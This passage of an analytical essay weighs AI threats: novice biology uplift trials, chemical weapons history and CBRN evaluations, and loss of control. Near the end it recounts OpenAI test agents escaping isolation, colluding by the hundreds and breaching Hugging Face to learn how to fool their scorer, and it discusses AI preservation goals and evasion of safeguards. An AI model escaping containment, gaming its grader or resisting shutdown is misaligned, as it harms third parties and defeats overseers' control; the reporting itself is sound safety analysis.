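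In September 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, about the same as the previous model's. RAND, a US research institute, has tested models more broadly. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports that RAND found the models had substantial expertise in biology and chemistry that could be used for harm as well as good.

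*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this knowledge a novice can use. Its 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex experiments, worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Some participants could use several AI models and the internet, and others could use only the internet.

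AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a little over threefold. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices without it and 22.2 per cent for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. Of the participants with AI, 89.6 per cent gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.

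Two details make the result less alarming. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. And in a long virology design task, the AI group did no better than the others, scoring 53 per cent against 58 per cent. Everyone in that task had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of AI's help in the other tasks was in finding the right knowledge. The comparison is also less clear because part of the instructions was omitted and the models sometimes refused to help.

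### Novices in a real laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from Active Site, a nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

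Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

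| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result. The AI group did better at growing cells, by a margin just short of statistical significance, and succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

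Specialists had expected far more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents forecast that 12 per cent would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

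The trial is weaker evidence for "no effect" than the percentages suggest. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect, including one large enough to worry about.

### Why a test score is not a weapon, and whether AI can coach

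To turn a correct answer into a weapon, a person needs hands-on skill, materials, equipment and time. Participants in the Active Site trial had a fully equipped laboratory, supplies and hourly pay for their time, but about 94 per cent failed to complete the core tasks. An attacker would have to arrange all of this in secret and then join the separate steps into one process, which the trial did not require. However, a determined attacker could take much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

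Materials for a biological weapon may be easier to obtain than they should be. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA filled an order containing the sequence of a past pandemic virus. When he wrote, US federal law did not require these companies to screen their orders. He supports making screening compulsory in addition to safeguards on AI models, not as a replacement for them.

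Hands-on skill is the hardest of the four to get from text. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and doing, such as how to recognise healthy cells by eye or keep a sample free of contamination. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lowered their estimate of how much it had helped them, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

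Amodei answers that AI can coach a novice through mistakes, so the novice does not need all the skill at the start. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives this some support, citing work in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus. The Active Site trial also gives some support, because its AI group started more tasks and got further through them, as people with a useful coach would.

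Other results from the same trial count against the coaching argument. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. In the DNA assembly task, the AI group made its first requests sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right things, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The benefits of good coaching should also have compounded from step to step. If three independent tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. The researchers estimated that success at the whole core sequence became only 1.3 times as likely, though with a wide margin of error.

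A coach also has to notice mistakes. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model made errors of scale, presented guesses as established figures, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it usually caught the mistakes, but the rest carried them forward, and novices are the least able to challenge it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

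The coaching argument therefore has modest support for the models of mid-2025, but later models could give different results. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. METR points out that trials may underestimate how much the models can help people who learn to use them well, and recommends large trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but METR thinks the shortage of people able to run such studies is a bigger obstacle than the money.

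Newer studies have mostly tested planning. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection published a trial in which novices used either its new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave novices material help. But the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because the trial mainly compared the two models with each other, it shows little about how much either one helps beyond an internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

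### The company tests behind stricter safeguards

AI companies have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for better trials. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that the company released the model under stricter protection because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. This standard requires less proof than showing that the model does give such help. It makes sense when a mistaken release could kill people, while a mistaken restriction would lead to some expense and inconvenience.

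Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The size of the uplift depends on the starting likelihood. Tripling a 1 per cent chance adds two percentage points, while tripling a 20 per cent chance adds forty.

What counts as success also matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a controlled trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial can show that AI improves a plan, but it doesn't test whether anyone could carry the plan out, and in groups this small one unusually able person can shift the average. The range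 of the Active Site estimate for laboratory work includes a doubling but stops just short of a tripling.

In later company tests, people produced better plans, but these still had serious gaps. In April 2026 Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos Preview helped people write a virology procedure. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the results, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per plan, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete procedure. People using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, so a newer model did not always lead to better plans.

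Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, as a precaution, but judged that it had not reached the higher one.

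The experts who tested that model for biological risks gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Staff with scientific training but less expertise also tried to design a dangerous agent with it, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

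In a defensive exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in AI models, had 16 hours to plan a response to an imaginary crop disease. Two were experts in plant disease and three were not. The experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. This suggests that AI may help a trained biologist moving into a new speciality more than it helps a complete novice. Trained biologists are rarer than novices, and by Amodei's account they are also less likely to want to kill.

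Amodei says that the filters Anthropic uses to block weapons-related answers account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it at first blocked almost all biology questions, including those from legitimate researchers. The expense of the filters suggests that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, though a company that sells itself partly on safety also has reasons to be seen using such safeguards.

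### The missing attack and the missing motive

State hackers use AI every week, while no AI-assisted biological attack is known. This is a good reason to put cyber first by present harm, but it is weaker evidence about a rare disaster. If the chance of an attack were 5 per cent a year, the chance of three years without one would still be about 86 per cent. Three years without an attack do count against very high estimates, since at 50 per cent a year the chance of that would be only one in eight.

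The relevant record is also short. By Amodei's account, models began to give substantial help only around the middle of 2025, and the leading companies tightened their safeguards at about the same time. Those safeguards may partly explain the lack of recorded attacks. Anthropic's September report on misuse listed biology among the seven areas in which the company had disrupted harmful activity, although such activity can fall far short of an attempted attack.

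This defence still leaves the case for putting biological weapons first dependent on trials with stand-in tasks and on judgements about people's motives, because there are no attacks to count. Those who put state hacking first can cite victims, dates and stolen files.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people might want to carry out a biological attack, even if AI made one possible for many. He says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. The attacker could easily catch the disease. Choosing particular victims is hard, and a slow epidemic doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. The work could also take months, and most disturbed individuals don't have that much patience.

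The Active Site trial gives a rough idea of how demanding such work is. Its participants received hourly pay and the promise of a bonus, and 25 of the 153 still dropped out or missed too many sessions. A fanatic might be more persistent than a paid volunteer, but would not be given a laboratory.

Amodei accepts that, with luck, no one may have both the motive and the ability to carry out a biological attack, but he regards this as "very flimsy protection". A wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Motives can change without warning, and people have already used AI in other kinds of attack. Ideological terrorists may also have the patience that disturbed loners lack, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. Advances in biology might one day make attacks more selective, which would remove one of the reasons not to carry them out.

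This last point depends on how likely an attacker is to succeed. One attacker is enough if that person has a fair chance of success, but if nearly all attempts fail, a disaster takes many attackers, and the rarity of people with the motive offers real protection. Evidence from mid-2025 suggests that most novices would fail even in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Amodei's reply will become stronger if newer models raise that success rate, so the next laboratory trials matter more to his case than further scores on written tests.

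### Loners compared with state hackers

The attacker in Amodei's argument is an individual or a small group, seldom a government. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often don't state their assumptions about the attacker, which makes their tests hard to interpret. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Amodei's biological attacker and a state hacking unit are at opposite ends of nearly all of these scales.

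| | Feared biological attacker | State hacking unit |
|---|---|---|
| Main shortage | Skill, equipment and often patience | Staff time |
| What AI could add | The ability to make a serious attempt | More operations, carried out faster |
| Willingness to act | Very rare | Routine |
| Pattern of harm | None in most years, perhaps a catastrophe in one | Frequent theft and espionage, few if any deaths |

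A trial with novices is therefore the right kind of evidence for Amodei's claim, but it is almost useless for judging state hackers, who already have the skills. Comparing the number of incidents doesn't make sense either, because a hundred intrusions by a state show that the cyber threat is active, but not how likely a single catastrophic biological release is.

Safeguards on commercial models also do more against a loner without resources than against a state. The loner will probably use whatever model is easiest to get, so filters at the leading companies can stop or delay many such people, unless an open-weight model is good enough. A state can run its own models and pay people to get round the filters on others.

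The distinction between the two kinds of attacker has become less clear in 2026. In February, as Zhang notes, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. In June the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August it said that frontier models could speed up state weapons programmes, among other efforts.

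States have a reason to avoid using biological weapons that does not apply to espionage, since a contagious agent can come back to infect their own people. Amodei, who is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. The governments whose hackers cause the most concern could therefore cooperate to prevent a biological attack by someone else.

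## Where chemical weapons fall

Nerve agents are not contagious, so they cannot start an epidemic that spreads back to the attacker's own people. This may be one reason governments have kept using chemical weapons in recent decades while mostly avoiding biological ones. The lack of contagion also limits the damage. AI companies' safety policies usually treat chemical and biological weapons together, but hardly anyone ranks chemical weapons as the most pressing AI danger.

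### One category, unequal attention

Companies treat chemical and biological weapons together because they worry that, in both cases, a model could coach someone with little training through dangerous laboratory work. Many use the label CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) applies a single threshold to all four. A model crosses it if its guidance would let a non-expert reliably make and use such a weapon, and adds materially to what public sources offer.

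Within this category, developers put most of their effort into biology. Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and 408 about hazardous chemistry. Reflection's biological tests included a trial with human participants, but its only test for chemical weapons was multiple-choice. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Claude's constitution, which sets out the model's principles, forbids help with all four kinds of weapon. But the additional filter Anthropic introduced in mid-2025 specifically targets biological weapons.

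Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts rated chemical weapons as part of a category that also includes cyberattacks, so the results include no separate ranking for chemical weapons.

Contagion explains most of the imbalance. If each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infection alone brings more than a thousand new cases without further action by the attacker. To harm a thousand times as many people with a chemical, an attacker needs roughly a thousand times as much of it and has to get it to them. Governments control many of the ingredients, so buying more also raises the risk of discovery.

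### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the main test of what a rich, skilled group can do with chemical weapons. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* recounts that the cult turned to violence after failing to gain influence through elections, and set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. It began with biological weapons. Members sprayed large amounts of botulinum toxin from trucks near US military bases, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, but nobody noticed because crude production had left the toxin harmless. By 1992 the cult had moved on to anthrax. When it released spores over a neighbourhood in 1993, some pets and birds died, but no people were harmed.

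Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, traced why the cult's biological programme failed, using interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led the project for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study, the programme failed at production and delivery. The chief biologist was a virologist with little skill in growing dangerous bacteria, and other microbes contaminated the cult's fermenters. One member fell into a vat of botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of botulism. A pump meant to spread anthrax "spouted like a whale", and when the sprayers worked, members misjudged the wind and missed their targets.

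The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It could buy the equipment and materials it needed on the open market, and it made sarin, a nerve agent. It released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 20 people in the two attacks by CNAS's count. Amodei puts the deaths in Tokyo at 14, with hundreds injured. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injured. The injury figures probably differ so widely because of how ill a person had to be to count as injured.

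The cult had largely solved production, at least in chemistry, but it never found an efficient way to spread what it made. Money was not the main obstacle. *Chemical/biological terrorism* notes that cult officials had acquired a Russian military helicopter and two drones, which they planned to fit with sprayers for use over major Japanese cities. The group had its own scientists and laboratories and spent about five years on the work, yet it killed 14 people in a crowded underground system.

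Secrecy also slowed the cult. Danzig's team called the police pursuit "remarkably lax", but even occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. An AI model cannot do much to reduce a group's fear of being raided.

Aum made its sarin without AI, and its worst technical failures were in biology. A virologist who has to work with bacteria needs help in a neighbouring field, and Anthropic's expert testers said Claude Mythos 5.1 could give that kind of help. AI might therefore help a modern Aum more with biological weapons than with chemical ones.

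One cult is weak evidence, and parts of its experience are out of date. Aum bought its materials before the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, took effect in 1997. Predictions from those years also show why forecasts need caution. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack by terrorists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Roughly 25 years after Aum's attacks, no such attack had happened.

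### Forty thousand molecules

In 2020 a Swiss security conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that looks for drugs for rare diseases, to explain how someone might misuse its technology. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how two of the company's scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, took software that normally steered away from toxic molecules and made it steer toward them. In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, it proposed 40,000 substances, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules. The software predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than VX.

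The researchers did not narrow down the list, or make or test anything on it. When Urbina and colleagues published the work in 2022, it became the standard example of the chemical danger from AI, and the company briefed the White House.

The 40,000 entries were predictions of toxicity alone and did not show whether anyone could make the substances in quantity, keep them stable or spread them. Attackers already had toxic molecules to choose from, such as VX, which dates from the 1950s. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what looks possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate such software without evidence that it made weapons easier to develop. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) concludes that making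 VX and similar agents requires expertise, controlled ingredients and specialised equipment far beyond most non-state groups.

A new molecule could still help an attacker, though more by avoiding notice than by killing more people. The treaty banning chemical weapons relies partly on lists of controlled chemicals. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, warn in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that thousands of relatives of known agents might be about as lethal yet fall outside current controls. They suggest that the OPCW use the same kind of software to find these gaps before attackers do.

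### What current models add

The OPCW advisers name the same obstacles of know-how, ingredients and equipment, but they find that AI can now do part of the planning. Automated laboratories that customers direct over the internet could also do some of the chemical handling, and the advisers cite a RAND study that identified 15 organisations operating them. Using AI and such a laboratory together, a person could in principle design and make a complex molecule without touching the ingredients, and authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. But advanced research centres still run most automated laboratories, and the advisers relied on published work and invited experts rather than running their own tests.

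The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models released up to October 2025 for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It wrote more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions and a similar set for biology. Specialists with doctorates scored only 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. The best models beat the biologists by up to 60 per cent, and their chemistry scores were catching up quickly. Every frontier model the institute tested also outperformed experts at diagnosing problems in laboratory experiments.

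The institute could get round the safeguards of every system it tested, but this usually took far less effort when the harmful request was unrelated to biological weapons. It does not give a separate figure for chemistry.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) summarises a benchmark of how much of this chemical knowledge passes to a user, which the company Scale AI built with help from a US government centre. The benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or harm. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent on their own and about 48 per cent with an AI model. The best model alone scored about 67 per cent, so, as in the biology studies, people did not get all the help the models could have provided. The models often identified a question as risky and answered it anyway. Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation, tested only written answers.

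*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of weapon types. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write attack plans, some with an unreleased model and some with only the internet. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

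The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved a score by at least a tenth of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant. Both conditions had to hold for people starting from nothing and for people revising an existing plan.

| Weapon | Model's help rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
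| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | Not assessed | No |

The estimated chances are for plans written with the model's help, and each is the lowest of several panel averages. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of existing plans, including how to avoid the police, but not the science. So the model could explain chemistry at an expert's level and still add little to what a search engine offered. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists could only estimate how they would have gone. Amazon added safeguards after the radiological result, and the model then passed a second round of tests.

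### States that already have chemists

Iraq killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988. In 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and Western governments blamed the Syrian government, which denied it. The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme is still unclear. The OPCW (2026) says that more than 100 locations may have been involved, and that inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025. In May 2026, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

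Assassins have used nerve agents as well. VX killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. The following year, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but a local woman later died from exposure to the poison.

None of these operations needed AI, and AI would probably have added little. Staff time does not limit a chemical assassination as it does a hacking campaign, because the killing takes only a small amount of the chemical and a few people to make it. A government with chemists and a chemical arsenal refrains from using them mainly because it fears exposure and retaliation, and a better AI model does not change that.

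Concealment could be an exception. If AI and automated laboratories reduce the need for specialists and for purchases that might expose a programme, a state could hide its programme more easily, or rebuild it after losing its experts. The OPCW advisers expect these changes to alter the signs inspectors look for. Chemical weapons would then be harder to police, though each weapon would be no deadlier.

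### The case for ranking chemistry higher

Chemical weapons may be the easiest mass-casualty weapon for a small group to complete. Aum tried to make both biological and chemical weapons, with the same leaders and the same money, and only the chemical weapons killed anyone. Danzig explained that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemicals, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". A language model can supply a recipe more easily than a feel for the work. In Gupta and colleagues' study, specialists estimated that the chemical plans were about four times as likely as the biological plans to cause mass casualties. An attacker who chose chemical weapons would also face weaker safeguards, and companies have tested less for this danger.

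This is a good argument that chemical attacks are more likely than biological ones over the next three years. It is weaker as an argument about AI, because the evidence that chemistry is easier comes largely from people who succeeded without AI. A fourfold difference in likelihood also matters little for expected harm if the usual chemical attack kills dozens and a biological one might kill millions. Ten attacks as deadly as the one in Tokyo would kill 140 people. Chemical weapons killed thousands at Halabja, but Iraq had an air force to deliver them.

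## The case for putting loss of control first

State hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons are dangerous only if someone wants to use them, but loss of control can result from how people trained an AI system or what they asked it to do, even if nobody intends harm. The fact that few people want to commit mass murder therefore offers no protection against it. People who put this threat first also say that the worst outcome could be permanent, and that people could have less time to notice and fix a problem if AI helps build its own successors.

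### The people making the case

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists loss of control alongside two other new kinds of catastrophe, chaos caused by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones. In May 2026, Bengio warned that machines with their own "preservation goals" could put humanity at risk of extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

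A system with a preservation goal tries to avoid shutdown or replacement. A presentation to the California State Assembly lists several ways such a goal could arise without anyone intending it. Models could pick it up from human writing, since humans want to survive. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, could also produce it as a means to another goal, because a system that is switched off can't finish its task.

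In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than people to pursue what people intend.

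This is Hubinger's personal estimate, and it is of little use for judging the risk up to the end of 2029. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models "low" and worries about future systems that could improve themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that such estimates often cover several routes to catastrophe, including people using AI as a weapon, and that inside a laboratory "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Some of Hubinger's 10 per cent may therefore reflect threats other than loss of control.

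### A failure that nobody can undo

People have made most dangerous technologies safer by studying accidents. Investigators examine a crashed aircraft, and engineers change the design to make later flights safer. Similarly, the victim of a cyber attack can restore its systems, and even the survivors of an epidemic can prepare better for the next one. If people permanently lost control of a very capable AI system, they would have no chance to apply what they learned, so safety measures would have to work before the first serious failure.

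Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that by then he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment.

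Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how people might lose control of AI without a single dramatic event. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he imagines agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Switching off one machine would do little to stop them, and each new source of income or computing power would make them harder to stop.

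The permanence of a loss of control would make it more harmful, but is not evidence that it will happen. Hardly anyone disputes that permanently losing control of a hostile superintelligence would be worse than a wave of state hacking. People disagree about whether current AI is leading to such a loss of control, and how fast.

### AI that helps to build AI

The argument about speed concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs and trains the next. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software.

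Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Choosing what to work on remains harder for the models. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful path. In 64 per cent of them, a Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the human's. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

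Human judgement therefore still limits the pace. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does 80 per cent of the work 50 times as fast, the whole process runs only about 4.6 times as fast, compared with 50 times if AI does all of it. As with a hacking unit's labour, automating the last part of the work makes the biggest difference, but it also removes the people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

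Today's models occasionally act against people's intentions. Anthropic describes how, in such a process, this tendency could become more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lost control. As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, and each generation misbehaves one and a half times as often as the last. After ten generations the rate would be about one in 17. People would have five years to notice and correct the trend if a new generation came every six months, but only ten months if one came every month. The trend could also run the other way. Anthropic allows that well-aligned models might solve the problem themselves, or be wise enough to stop.

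Critics doubt that AI will soon start improving itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says that the increase in AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". The article also notes that Anthropic made its case days after filing confidentially to go public. A company about to go public benefits if people believe its product is immensely powerful, though it benefits less if they believe the product might kill everyone.

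Concern about self-improvement extends beyond Anthropic. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

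The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a rough count that about a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The wording was mild enough for people with different fears to support it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI worry about losing control of it, but they were not ranking that danger against others.

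### The breach of Hugging Face

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability to retrieve a hidden answer. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble, but the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

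The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the wider internet, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, then spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

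Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early news reports said the agents wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce them. The agents had read the public description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

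The agents were surprisingly well organised. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big], gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. At times, however, agents got in each other's way.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI started to trace the attack to its own agents only after an internal alert on 19 July, and it publicly disclosed the connection on 21 July.

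OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw some of them using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that those on call advised there was no need to stop it. By the end of the attack, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code.

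OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. It now isolates tests more strictly and monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

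### Forty-four earlier incidents

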